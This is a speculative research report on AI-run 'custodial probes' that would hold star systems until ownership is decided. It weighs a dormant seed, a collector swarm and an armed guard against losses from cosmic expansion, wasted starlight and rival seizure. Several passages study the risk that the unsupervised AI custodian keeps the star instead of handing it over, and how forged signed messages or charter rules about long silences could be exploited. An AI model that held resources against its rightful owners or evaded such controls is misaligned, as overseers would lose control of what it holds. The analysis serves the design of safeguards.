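# How much custodial space probes should build and defend before ownership is settled

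## What a custodial probe is and the three levels of activity

A custodial probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star system and holds it in trust until someone decides who owns it. Nobody could build one today. The idea grows out of work by researchers who think advanced AI may make interstellar launches possible before ownership of the stars is settled.

Part of their concern is timing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, describes how AI that speeds up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Hard-to-reverse decisions would then arrive in quick succession, including decisions about races to grab resources beyond Earth. They are also concerned about the stakes. According to *Space governance*, a review of the field by the career-advice organisation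 80,000 Hours, almost all of humanity's long-run future could lie beyond Earth, and that future could go irreversibly wrong. The review also rates the path to making a real difference as much less clear here than in some of the other areas it recommends most highly, a caveat that applies to the rest of this report.

If the choice is large and permanent, there is a case for making it slowly. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists delaying decisions on space governance and adopting explicitly temporary arrangements as ways to keep options open. The most concrete proposal for going slowly comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, governments delay superintelligent AI until 2040. According to readers' summaries, a supplement on space raises the idea of handing out 10% of space resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium,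 and so on.

Under that schedule, 70% of everything would still have no owner after the release at the thousand-year mark. If the intervals kept growing tenfold, as "and so on" suggests, the last tenth would be released after ten billion years.

Beyond caution, some of the waiting gives people time to work out rules for owners. Any allocation would probably restrict what owners may do, and people do not yet know how to write some of those restrictions. A commenter in the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040* points to the supplement's treatment of torture and slavery, which acknowledges that fixing the exact boundaries might take "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Releasing resources in rounds also lets people correct mistakes from the previous round. One critic of the supplement would instead release resources by distance, allocating everything within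 1,000 light-years now and leaving each further 1,000-light-year shell to some later competition or civic process.

### Why anyone would launch first

Leaving a star unallocated does not keep it free. States agreed in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 not to appropriate outer space. But *Two commons, one pattern* (Wood, 2026), which discusses the oceans and outer space, observes that places that belong to everyone tend to end up with whoever arrives first and has the means to use them. At least one government already uses first-mover language officially. *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (Dinner, 2026) reports a US declaration that American citizens have the right to develop and settle the solar system under American law, although the document carries no new money or programmes.

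In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) examine whether a first mover could make an early lead last. They think that capturing scarce assets that have no substitute, and denying them to rivals, could help a first mover entrench its position. Their question concerns access to space from Earth, so it carries over to other stars only if star systems take fewer resources to hold than to capture. Nobody knows whether interstellar conflict would be defence-dominant in this sense. If it is, people could deliberate for a thousand years about a star that somebody else took in the second century of that deliberation and cannot be made to give back.

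A simpler alternative to custody is for everyone to delay launching until the rules are ready, which requires no probe at the destination and no rules for one. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) suggests that it may be worth delaying launches for reflection, and perhaps until technology is near its limits. But a delay has to bind every party able to launch, because a single defector travelling close to the speed of light would gain a lead that nobody could make up. A custodial probe is a hedge against such a defector, since it lets a trusted party arrive early and keep the destination open.

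Launching custodial probes as a hedge could set off the race they are meant to pre-empt, unless other parties can inspect them beforehand or, better, help send them. Other parties can see a launch but cannot easily tell the intentions behind it, and from a distance a probe sent to hold a star for humanity looks much like one sent to hold it for its makers.

### One probe from launch to handover

Take a star 100 light-years away and a probe that cruises at half the speed of light. Both figures are illustrative.

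Before launch, the sender (the government, company or coalition of states that dispatches the probe) writes a charter that sets out what the probe may build, what it may do to others and what it must hand over. The charter must also name the body whose decision on ownership will count, which need not be the sender. The probe leaves in year 0 and reaches the star in year 200. It slows down, surveys the system and radios home, and the report arrives in year 300.

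From year 200 on, the custodian has to make decisions at the star. The custodian is whatever actually controls the probe on site, usually an AI system. A question it sends home takes 100 years to arrive and the answer takes another 100 to return, so no one supervises it in the ordinary sense. It relies on the charter, its own judgement and any messages that reach it.

Suppose the debate at home ends in year 1,000, at the third release on the AI Futures Project's schedule. The decision on who owns which star systems is the allocation, and the time between the probe's launch and the allocation is the waiting period, here 1,000 years. News of the allocation travels at the speed of light and reaches the star in year 1,100. By then the custodian has held the system for 900 years. For the last 100 of those years, the system had rightful owners, but the custodian could not yet know who they were.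 It checks that the message is genuine and hands over control. If the owners set out in year 1,000 at the probe's speed, they arrive in year 1,200, so for another century they can act at the star only through machines already there. A charter has to settle whether the custodian hands over control when the message arrives or when the owners do, because a custodian that may wait for the owners keeps control for longer.

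An early launch saves little time in this example. If the sender had waited for the allocation and launched in year 1,000, its probe would have arrived in year 1,200. With a custodial probe already there, the owners' instructions take effect in year 1,100. The owners gain one century after waiting ten, plus any head start on construction, leaving aside the starlight wasted in the meantime. For a star this close, then, the argument for launching early rests mostly on keeping out rivals, meaning anyone, of human or other origin, who tries to take a held system before the allocation. An early launch saves more time at greater distances or lower speeds. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need 1,000 years for the same trip, so launching early would save the owners 900 years.

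This story and every comparison between levels of activity depend on two assumptions. One is that no ship or signal travels faster than light. Without that limit, the sender could supervise the probe, and most of the difficulty would go away.

The other is that the custodian can authenticate later instructions. The standard method is a digital signature. The sender keeps a secret signing key and installs a matching verification key aboard before launch, which the probe uses to accept messages signed with the secret key and reject forged or altered ones. For this to work over a thousand years, the mathematics must resist code-breaking for that long and nobody may steal the key. Those are strong demands, and if either is not met, no level of activity is safe, because a rival with a forged allocation could take the star without a fight. Authentication also establishes only who signed a message,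 not whether the signer still has the right to decide. Forethought wants its on-board guardians to accept policy updates from "legitimate authorities", and a valid signature from a body that has since fallen to a coup would not meet that standard.

### The three levels

What the custodian does during its 900 years can vary a great deal. Three levels of activity cover most of the range.

At the lowest level of activity, the probe is a dormant seed. It might sit on a small icy body in the outer reaches of the system with almost everything switched off except a receiver pointed towards home, a clock and a few instruments that monitor the sky. It carries a seed factory, equipment that can copy itself and build larger machines from local material. The probe leaves the planets, asteroids and starlight as it found them. When the allocation arrives, it starts the factory and makes it available to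 the owners.

The idea of a probe that waits is old. Before 1961, the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed probes as a way for civilisations to make contact. *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), a blog article from Centauri Dreams, follows the idea through to later speculation that ancient alien probes might still be active nearby, watching and reporting. In the early 1980s Robert Freitas searched for such probes with visual observations of the Lagrange points, where a craft can keep station with little fuel. Those imagined probes only observed, whereas a custodial probe holds a place for somebody else. That job makes a dormant seed awkward, because the seed has to be able to wake in time. Whether it can depends on two quantities. Build-up time is how long the custodian needs to go from the state its charter permits to industrial control of the system. Warning time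 is the interval between seeing a rival's launch and the rival's arrival. If a rival sets out from 10 light-years away at half the speed of light, the light of its launch takes 10 years to arrive and the rival takes 20, which leaves 10 years of warning.

One level up, the custodian builds in advance. Over the first few centuries it takes apart asteroids or a small planet to make a collector swarm, or Dyson swarm, of many satellites that together capture much of the star's output. By year 1,100 the owners inherit a running power supply instead of rock and ice. The custodian holds the swarm in escrow, meaning that it builds and maintains the machinery but only the owners named in the allocation may use it. The custodian may draw enough power for repairs, and the rest goes unused or into storage.

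Here too, the engineering half has a precedent. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) describes a class of interstellar "Philosopher" probes with AI advanced enough to build infrastructure for later missions. It gives the example of Stephen Baxter's story "Star Call", whose probe can build beamed-power equipment at Alpha Centauri. The escrow half is new and is the weaker of the two, because an escrow agent holding a buyer's money on Earth answers to courts and a licensing authority, while the probe would build the vault and maintain the lock itself, with no one else nearby.

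At the highest level, the custodian is an armed guard. Its telescopes watch nearby stars for launches. Some years before a rival is due, the custodian sends a warning. If the craft keeps coming, the custodian fires a large laser at it or throws material into its path, since hitting even a small fragment at half the speed of light does enormous damage. Stone and colleagues consider a version of this much closer to home, in which a first mover uses kinetic interceptors, weapons that destroy by collision, to keep others from reaching space at all. A charter could in principle allow either weapons or a collector swarm without the other, but the separation may be hard to maintain, since a swarm that can beam power across a planetary system can also point the beam at a visitor.

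Each step up from the dormant seed may preserve more for the eventual owners, the first by having wealth ready for them and the second by stopping others from taking the system. Each step also gives the custodian more power to keep what it holds when ownership is allocated.

### Where the idea stands in print

The literature is thin and very recent. The AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026 as a recommendation about AI policy, not a prediction, and it lists the supplement, "Space Governance Plan", under "Speculative Analysis". "Space Governance Plan" presents its tranche schedule as an option and does not claim to have worked out the consequences for who looks after the unreleased stars. It also suggests in passing that every colonising probe carry a watchman AI to stop the colony from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought developed that suggestion into a full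 proposal on 26 August 2026.

A custodial probe combines the two ideas by posting a watchman of some kind to stars that the schedule has not yet released. This combination is an inference, as are the three levels of activity, from dormant seed to armed guard, and no published work appears to compare the levels. "Custodial probe", "charter" and "allocation" are working labels with no established use in the field. The combination also stretches Forethought's published proposal in an important way. Forethought designed its watchman for systems whose inhabitants would notice what it did and could complain or resist, but a custodian in a system that belongs to no one yet would be alone.

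## First estimate what is lost while ownership stays undecided

The eventual owners of a star lose something every year it stays unowned, and the size of that loss should determine how much a charter lets the custodian do about it. They can lose in three ways. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, stars burn their fuel with nobody collecting the light, and a rival may take the whole system. A dormant seed is enough to deal with expansion, because only an early departure matters for that. Only a collector swarm saves starlight. Stopping a rival takes weapons, or a seed that can wake up in time.

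### Galaxies beyond reach

Gravity holds neighbouring galaxies together in groups, but the space between groups is growing, and the growth is speeding up. A probe or radio signal that sets out for another group too late will never arrive, because the remaining distance grows faster than it can travel.

Toby Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a light signal leaving Earth today could eventually reach places that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away, and no further. About 20 billion galaxies lie inside that sphere. Its radius shrinks by about one light-year a year. For small changes, a sphere's volume shrinks by three times the proportion its radius does, so the yearly loss is 3 divided by 16.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or roughly three galaxies a year. The loss reaches about 0.02% after a million years, 2% after 100 million, 20% after a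 billion and 80% after ten billion. By the same arithmetic, waiting 1,000 years would lose one part in 5 million.

These shares hardly change for slower craft, down to about 2% of the speed of light, but the sphere that slower craft can reach is smaller. A craft limited to a tenth of light speed can reach only a thousandth as much matter as one that travels at almost light speed. Ord therefore thinks a year's delay is worth taking if it makes spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster, or raises the chance of surviving to the launch date by as much. Ord (2020) had already argued in *The Precipice* that only the relative loss matters, though he granted that losing whole galaxies every year sounds like a reason to hurry.

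For most custodial probes, waiting to settle ownership loses nothing to cosmic expansion. Gravity binds the Milky Way and about 54 other galaxies into the Local Group, which will still be together in 150 billion years, when every other galaxy will be out of reach. Only a charter for probes bound for other galaxy groups needs to account for expansion.

Even there an early launch is not enough, because news of the allocation has to reach the probes too. By Ord's figures, probes that leave now and travel steadily at 99% of the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now about 16.3 billion light-years away. A message sent more than about 165 million years later could never reach the farthest probes, so they would hold their galaxies forever without being able to learn who owned them. Probes at half the speed of light could reach galaxies only out to about 8 billion light-years, but a message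 sent ten billion years from now could still reach all of them.

This assumes that the expansion keeps accelerating as the standard cosmological model predicts. The acceleration comes from dark energy, which physicists do not understand well. If dark energy thins out fast enough as space grows, the limit on reachable galaxies disappears. If it becomes denser, the expansion could eventually tear galaxies apart, leaving everyone much less time. When Ord wrote, measurements fitted the standard model to within about 10% but did not exclude the alternatives.

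### Starlight that nobody collects

A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years. Waiting 1,000 years wastes one ten-millionth of its lifetime output, and waiting a million years wastes one ten-thousandth. An owner might care more about the light still to come. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old, so as shares of its remaining output, these losses are roughly twice as large.

The absolute waste is enormous. On Ord's figures, the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and humanity uses about 12 trillion, so one second of sunlight would cover a million years of present consumption. But a charter has to measure the waste as a share of the star's output, because the competing risks also threaten a share of that output.

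Heavy stars burn out much sooner than the Sun. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses the approximation that a star's lifetime falls with the cube of its mass. A star ten times as heavy as the Sun would then last about 10 million years. Waiting 1,000 years to collect its light would waste one part in 10,000 of its output, and waiting a million years would waste a tenth. Such a star burns ten times the Sun's fuel in a thousandth of the time, so it shines about 10,000 times as brightly. Leaving its light uncollected for 1,000 years therefore wastes as much as leaving the Sun's uncollected for 10 million years. The cube rule is crude, but a more exact one would still show far greater losses at heavy stars.

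Small stars lose much less by waiting. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, and the longest-lived should shine for about 20 trillion years, so they would lose 0.005% of their light in a billion-year wait. A schedule that releases every kind of star at the same rate doesn't account for these differences. If the AI Futures Project's intervals kept growing tenfold, every Sun-like star now shining in the last tenth to be released would burn out first. Releasing the heaviest stars early would avoid most of the waste and leave as much time as anyone wants to deliberate about the small ones.

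The importance of this loss also depends on whether the owners can use anything besides starlight. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. Ord points out that dropping matter into a black hole turns 5.7% of its mass into light, at least 57 times as much. If the owners could do that or something similar, almost all the usable energy of a Sun-like star would remain after a billion years. The only reason to build them a collector swarm in advance would then be to give them a head start.

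Patient owners might not want the head start, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that the same energy could support a trillion times as much computation if its owner waited 500 billion years. He adds that hardware may not work in such cold and that other researchers have questioned the idea.

### Why safety outweighs speed

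The best-known estimate of what delay would lose is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which counts the lives that the stars could support. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes ours, has 10¹³ stars, and that the power of each could run 10⁴² computing operations per second. Simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. A century's delay therefore forgoes about 10³⁸ lives, and a one-second delay forgoes about 10²⁹. If the stars supported only biological humans, ten billion to each, the loss would still be over 10¹³ lives per second.

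Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing the risk of catastrophe matters more than sending collectors to every star as soon as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any delay that people could realistically cause would lose a tiny part of the total, whereas a catastrophe that ended civilisation or permanently crippled it would lose nearly everything. He reckons that cutting this risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million years is 1% of a future that lasts a billion years. Ord's figure for expansion is of a similar size, with a delay of about 50 million years putting 1% of the reachable universe out of reach.

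The same trade applies to a single star, except that the danger is now that the custodian keeps the star. A swarm that catches 1,000 years of light from a Sun-like star saves one ten-millionth of the light the star will ever give off. If allowing the swarm raises the chance that the custodian keeps the star by more than one in ten million, the owners lose on average. Forethought accepts that perfect reliability is out of reach today, and a risk of one in ten million is so close to perfect reliability that nobody could now vouch for it.

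Bostrom's conclusion rests on two assumptions that some people reject. One is that lives that do not yet exist count as much as those that do. Some utilitarians hold a "person-affecting" view, on which extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist or will exist, not because it prevents extra lives. Bostrom agrees that these utilitarians should give speed more weight, because people alive now benefit from space resources only if they live long enough. People with this view have reason to favor distributing a tenth of resources at the start, and less reason to favor holding the rest in custody for a thousand years.

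The other assumption is that a benefit does not lose value merely because it comes later. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year would value a star received in 1,000 years at about 1/23,000 of the same star today. For that person, the delay alone removes nearly all of the star's value, and nothing a custodian builds or defends could make up for it. Bostrom says his view can hold under some discounting, but it could not hold under 1% a year for 1,000 years.

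The phrase "astronomical waste" has changed meaning since Bostrom coined it to describe the cost of delay. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry in a wiki for the effective altruism community, writers now typically use it for the cost of failed or flawed expansion, which is the loss Bostrom ranked first.

### Rivals and the cost of racing

A rival can take the whole system. There appears to be no published estimate of how likely human rivals are to do this, but we can calculate the probability at which the expected loss would equal the loss from wasted starlight. At a Sun-like star, that probability is one in ten million over 1,000 years and one in ten thousand over a million years. A takeover would require only one government or company that prefers a certain prize now to a possible share later, and many would have the opportunity over a thousand years, so one in ten million seems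 far too low an estimate of the risk.

A loss to the owners need not be a loss to the world, however. A rival who takes a star will presumably use it, whereas uncollected starlight helps no one. If the rival's use were 90% as good as the owners', the break-even chance over 1,000 years would rise to one in a million. By Bostrom's accounting, a usurper who filled the system with people living good lives would have wasted very little, though the taking would still be unjust. The damage is worst when rivals use the star badly or spend its resources on reaching the next one.

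The economist Robin Hanson modelled the second possibility in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, colonists land small craft at stars, grow there and launch more craft. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star, so whoever arrives first keeps it. After enough generations, the descendants of those who moved fastest hold the frontier, whatever the first settlers wanted, because everyone who spent time or resources on anything else has fallen behind.

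The core of the model is a simple ratio:

G = R / (C × A)

Here R is what a colony can spend on launching, C is the cost of each craft, and A is the number of craft that must set out for one to survive the trip. G is then the number of successful new colonies that each colony founds, as long as empty stars are easy to find. The frontier settles at the highest average speed that keeps G at 1. If G were higher, some colonists could accept fewer new colonies in exchange for speed and pull ahead. So each colony at the frontier spends everything on launches and founds, on average, one new colony. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire.

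The energy needed for high speed shows how wasteful such a race could be. Close to light speed, the energy a craft needs rises in proportion to its time-dilation factor, the factor by which time on board slows down. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes more than three times the energy and brings the craft to a star 1,000 light-years away about nine years earlier. A civilisation with no competitors would not use that much extra energy to save nine years, but in Hanson's race those years decide who owns the star.

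In Hanson's wildfire scenario, colonists racing to expand use up the resources that support fast growth and mostly leave those that are slower to exploit. Hanson thinks collecting most of a star's light might take them too long, so the wave could pass through a region and leave its starlight unused. The eventual owners would still find a shining star, but the racers would have used up the easy material, which a custodial probe's seed factory also needs to get started.

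Forethought calls it "pretty unclear" how much racing would waste, because nobody knows whether colonists could quickly harvest most of a star's energy to speed up their probes or launch more of them. In its worst case, racing wastes much of the possible value of space and favours the spread of "locust" value systems, which are devoted only to acquiring and consuming. As a safeguard, Forethought would have on-board guardians stop any launch that breaks rules against racing.

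Hanson's own paper contains reasons to share the doubt. He left out property rights and other coordination between colonies, and slower waves of settlers with different preferences. His selection effect also needs many generations of colonies, and a thousand years allows for few at interstellar distances. Any race in the first millennium would have to come from people who expected one and tried to get ahead of it. But a race would be hard to stop once it had begun. Hanson wrote in a mailing-list post of March 1998 that the cost of catching colonists who slip ahead of the wave grows roughly exponentially with their lead.

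### When other civilisations might arrive

Rivals could also be alien civilizations. Hanson and colleagues give the most explicit estimate of when they might turn up, starting from the puzzle of why humans exist so early. Suppose that evolution must complete several very unlikely steps to produce a species like ours. The chance that a planet completes them all in time then rises steeply with the time available, in proportion to that time raised to the power n, where n is the number of steps. Planets around small, long-lived stars have vastly more time than Earth, so most advanced life should appear far in the future, and humanity looks strangely early.

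"Grabby" civilisations could explain why a species finds itself early in the universe's history. They expand fast, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Any species that sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared before they filled the universe.

The model has three parameters. The first is n, the number of hard steps, which the paper estimates from Earth's history. Hard steps that all happen to succeed should be spaced about evenly through the time available, which is 5.4 billion years in total. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which implies roughly 12 steps, and about 1.1 billion years remain before Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life, which implies roughly 4. The paper settles on 6 as a cautious middle value. To estimate the second parameter, how often grabby civilisations arise, it assumes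 that humanity's date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of those civilisations' birth dates. The third is their expansion speed, which the paper infers from the fact that astronomers see no such civilisations. Slow expanders would cover large patches of the sky, but a civilisation expanding at close to light speed arrives soon after its light does, so it is unsurprising that observers see none. The paper concludes that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

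On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe, and humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If they expand at half the speed of light and n is 6, the chance of a meeting is 1% within 19 million years, 25% within about 490 million and 75% within 2.2 billion. At three-quarters of light speed with n at 12, the same chances apply within 6 million, 190 million and 880 million years.

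These are the times until two expanding frontiers meet somewhere between their origins. If humanity had not expanded, the other civilisation would take about twice as long to reach a star near Earth. Neighbours inside the Milky Way are less likely still. At the middle estimate, we should expect even one other civilisation in our galaxy's past only if more than 10,000 civilisations stay small for every one that expands.

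The model relies heavily on a single observation, humanity's own date. A related argument by S. Jay Olson, whose models Hanson and colleagues adapted, assumes that our cosmic time is close to typical, and *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time* (2019) identifies this assumption as crucial. Hanson and colleagues make a narrower assumption about humanity's rank, but their dates are also wrong if humanity is an outlier. The puzzle of humanity's early date also depends on small stars being able to host advanced life. If n is low and habitable planets do not last much longer than Earth, humans are not especially early and no deadline is needed to explain their date. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge this and call their model "plausibly over-simplified".

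The empty sky could also have other causes. Ord describes how an expanding civilisation could stay invisible by holding back conspicuous activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer reach anyone ahead of the frontier. Adrian Kent's *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) suggests that cosmic selection may extinguish species that advertise themselves, or that intelligent species keep quiet out of caution. If any of these explanations is right, the empty sky is poor evidence about how many rivals exist or how fast they travel, and a rival could be much nearer than the model implies. Kent's first suggestion would also count against building collector swarms, since dimming a star is conspicuous.

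### Which loss dominates

The first three rows of the table show losses that an unattended wait would certainly cause if the estimates are right. The last row shows the chance of an event.

| | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable galaxies lost to expansion | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 5,000 | 20% |
| Light lost from a Sun-like star | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
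| Light lost from a star of ten solar masses | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | all of it |
| Chance of meeting a grabby civilisation | far below 1% | below 1% | above 25%, or above 75% in the faster scenario |

If ownership stays undecided for a thousand years, most of the loss would come from human rivals. Cosmic expansion would put no nearby stars out of reach and almost none of the rest, and the starlight lost during the wait is worth saving only if doing so adds practically no risk. A charter for this period therefore has reason to guard against other people's launches, but very little reason to permit a swarm at a Sun-like star.

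Over a million years, starlight and expansion each account for a loss of about a fiftieth of a percent or less, so human rivals are still the greater threat unless the sender can hold the chance of a seizure below about one in ten thousand. Distance no longer protects anything in the galaxy by then, because a craft at half the speed of light can cross the Milky Way in about 200,000 years. The heaviest stars are an exception because they lose a tenth of their light or more, so a swarm could be worth some risk there.

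If ownership stays undecided for a billion years, every loss is large. If the grabby aliens model is roughly right, rivals still cause the largest loss, but those rivals are now aliens. If the model is wrong and humans have found a way to bind one another, the largest loss for other galaxy groups comes from cosmic expansion, at about 20%, and the largest for the Milky Way comes from energy radiated as starlight, at about 10% for a Sun-like star. On Bostrom's reasoning, a wait that long would have to cut the risk of a permanently bad outcome by ten percentage points or more to be worthwhile.

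## Sending a dormant seed probe

A dormant seed does less at the star than a collector swarm or an armed guard would, but it is still hard to get there and keep ready. It has to cross interstellar space, stop without help, find usable material, survive for centuries, listen for news of the allocation and start its factory when the right message comes. If it fails at any step, the owners have nothing at the star, and they may be even worse off if it starts the factory without the right message.

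Nobody has built a spacecraft that can copy itself, which is the central part of this job. According to *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), self-assembling systems are the only hardware that copies itself today, and nobody seemed to have assessed whether a self-copying spacecraft is feasible with current or near-future technology. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, responded to the same gap by calling for more people to work out how hard such machines would be to build.

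*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), by two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the most detailed attempt so far to work out how humanity could send self-copying probes to every galaxy it can still reach. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does and to automate any task that people can do, but they do not try to predict when.

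### Crossing and braking

Armstrong and Sandberg's payload is effectively a seed, and their estimates of its weight go up to 500 tonnes, the weight of a fusion-powered self-copying factory that Freitas designed in 1980 on very cautious assumptions. Their working figure is 30 grams. They point out that an acorn weighing one gram builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns, and they estimate that the AI and blueprints would need only a few grams of storage. The comparison is limited, though, because an acorn has soil, air and rain and doesn't have to make computer chips.

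A launcher that stays at home, such as a long magnetic gun, gives the craft its speed. Nothing at the destination will stop it, so the craft has to carry its own rockets and fuel for braking. The rocket equation, in its relativistic form, links speed to weight:

v / c = tanh( E × ln( M / m ) )

Here v is the speed the craft has to lose, c is the speed of light, M is the craft's mass before braking and m is the mass of the payload. E measures how much push the engine gets from its fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg put it at 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the mass ratio, a modest increase in speed multiplies the fuel needed. To brake a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light with fission rockets, the craft must weigh 31 tonnes, which they round up to 35.

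Launching that craft takes about as much energy as humanity now uses in nine or ten months, before losses in the launcher. (This takes present use as about 20 trillion watts, more than Ord's 12 trillion.) A 500-tonne seed at the same speed would need a craft of about 500 million tonnes and nearly 12 million years of humanity's present energy use, so only a sender that already collects much of the Sun's light could launch it. At a tenth of the speed of light, the same seed needs a craft of about 6,300 tonnes and between four and five years of present energy use. A sender racing a rival therefore has reason to choose a tiny seed, the kind engineers know least about how to build.

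Energy hardly limits a sender with a complete collector swarm. "Eternity in Six Hours" takes its title from the time such a swarm would need to launch two fusion-powered probes at each of about 760 million galaxies. By the same method, a swarm could send one 35-tonne probe to every star in the Milky Way in about three weeks. A sender with that much energy has no need for seeds that launch more seeds, so a charter could forbid onward launches at no real loss. Armstrong and Sandberg add that direct launches leave few generations between the first senders and the last colony, which gives the race Hanson describes little time to select for wasteful colonists.

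The most common cause of failure on this leg may be a collision with dust. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, which is the most that Armstrong and Sandberg expect a probe to survive. They would send 40 probes to each galaxy at that speed so that one arrives, but only two at 50% or 80% of light speed. Those numbers are for the thin dust between galaxies. Dust is much denser inside the Milky Way, where a probe to a nearby star would spend its whole journey. Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest points of the design. A careful sender would launch several seeds at each star, and the charter would then have to specify which survivor is the custodian.

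### Making machines from rock

Armstrong and Sandberg expect asteroids to be the most widely available places for a seed to land once it has stopped. Peter Marinko, who has spent his career in metallurgy and process engineering, thinks other writers give only a sentence to turning the asteroid into machinery. His *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) begins with the problem of separating useful minerals from waste. Processing plants on Earth do this by letting the minerals settle, float or sink in water, but an asteroid has almost no gravity and no liquid water. Magnets and electric fields might work instead, but nobody has shown this at industrial scale, and both methods work badly on fine, clinging dust.

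The next requirement is a furnace, but its heat-resistant lining has to be made in a furnace. The furnace also needs carbon or hydrogen to strip oxygen from the ore, and a seed with no air or water to spare has to recover every gram. Marinko knows of no study that works through this loop process by process.

His third difficulty is closure, the share of its own parts that a factory can make. The 1980 NASA study assumed 90–96%, with deliveries from home covering the rest. The missing parts are the hardest to make, such as chips, precision bearings, sensors and even wire insulation, which on Earth usually comes from the petrochemical industry. At 96% closure, a 500-tonne seed carrying 100 tonnes of the parts it cannot make would run out of them after building 2,500 tonnes of machinery, which is fewer than three doublings. The supply would last longer if the factory made simple products such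 as mirrors and struts, which contain no chips.

Marinko's readers answered some of these points. Certain asteroids contain metallic iron and nickel that need no smelting from ore, and concentrated sunlight can melt these metals. A spinning drum can substitute for gravity, and a factory might make insulation from the organic compounds in carbon-rich asteroids. One reader called chip-making by far the biggest hurdle. Marinko accepts that no law of physics forbids a self-copying probe.

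His objections apply most strongly to a sender using today's methods. Anyone able to launch 6,300 tonnes at a tenth of the speed of light would probably have long experience of industry in space, and so would likely have better methods, but those methods might not fit into 500 tonnes, let alone 30 grams. The sender could test this cheaply before launch by putting a seed on an asteroid in the Solar System, sending it nothing more, and waiting to see whether it builds a second seed that builds a third.

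### Lasting, listening and waking

The seed in the 100-light-year example travels for 200 years and then waits for 900. Marinko points out that engineers have almost no evidence about machines older than about 50 years, the age of the Voyager spacecraft, so this seed would have to last 22 times as long as Voyager has. Over such periods, radiation knocks atoms out of place and makes metals brittle. Solder joints creep, tin grows fine whiskers that can short a circuit, and bare metal surfaces weld together in a vacuum.

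Burying the seed in ice would shield it from radiation, and Voyager has lasted partly because its operators switched off instruments and relied on spares. Neither measure stops ageing, and repair equipment ages too, so the seed probably could not stay dormant for a thousand years without a break. It would have to switch on at intervals, test itself and replace worn-out parts, and its charter has to allow that much industry. Armstrong and Sandberg think that probes with the right system of backups could stay in place indefinitely. But they are describing "police probes", which a civilisation might leave across the universe to stop its own dissidents from escaping, and which would not be holding anything for a future owner.

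A dormant seed needs little power to listen. A one-megawatt transmitter with a 300-metre dish, working at a wavelength of 3 centimetres, could send roughly ten bits a second to a 10-metre antenna 100 light-years away. A short signed message would take minutes to receive. But a 30-gram seed cannot carry a 10-metre antenna, so it would have to build one on arrival, before going dormant. Contact also depends on people at home still having a transmitter, remembering the seed and knowing where to point the beam a thousand years after launch.

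At the last step, the seed may miss the real message or wake without one. Extra receivers reduce both risks. Suppose each receiver has a 10% chance of dying during the wait and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. A seed with one receiver misses the allocation 10% of the time and wakes wrongly 1% of the time. If it has three and acts when any two agree, it misses the allocation about 3% of the time and wakes wrongly about 0.03% of the time. Those gains are the best case because they require the receivers to fail independently, and old age or a design fault would tend to affect all three.

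Silence is harder to plan for because the custodian cannot tell what caused it. If nothing has arrived after 3,000 years, the antenna may be broken, the sender's civilisation may be gone, or the debate over ownership may still be going on. If the charter tells the custodian to stay dormant, one bad component could leave the star unused forever. A charter that tells it to start the factory after a fixed period would let anyone who can block the signal, including the custodian itself, cause the factory to start. A safer rule would have the custodian respond to a long silence only by building a new, larger antenna and waiting again.

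### How long a seed takes to become powerful

Armstrong and Sandberg would power their launches with a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, built by taking Mercury apart. Their plan is the best available picture of what a seed might do once activated. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Machines use the power to dig up material, launch it into space and make it into thin mirrors and generators, which orbit the Sun and beam power back for more digging.

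They assume that a third of the captured sunlight reaches Mercury as usable power, that a tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, and that half the planet is suitable for collectors. Each batch takes five years to process and place in orbit. On these assumptions, Mercury would be dismantled in 31 years and 85 days, mostly in the last four years. Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, quotes a build time of about 36 years, which presumably includes the five years needed to process the last batch.

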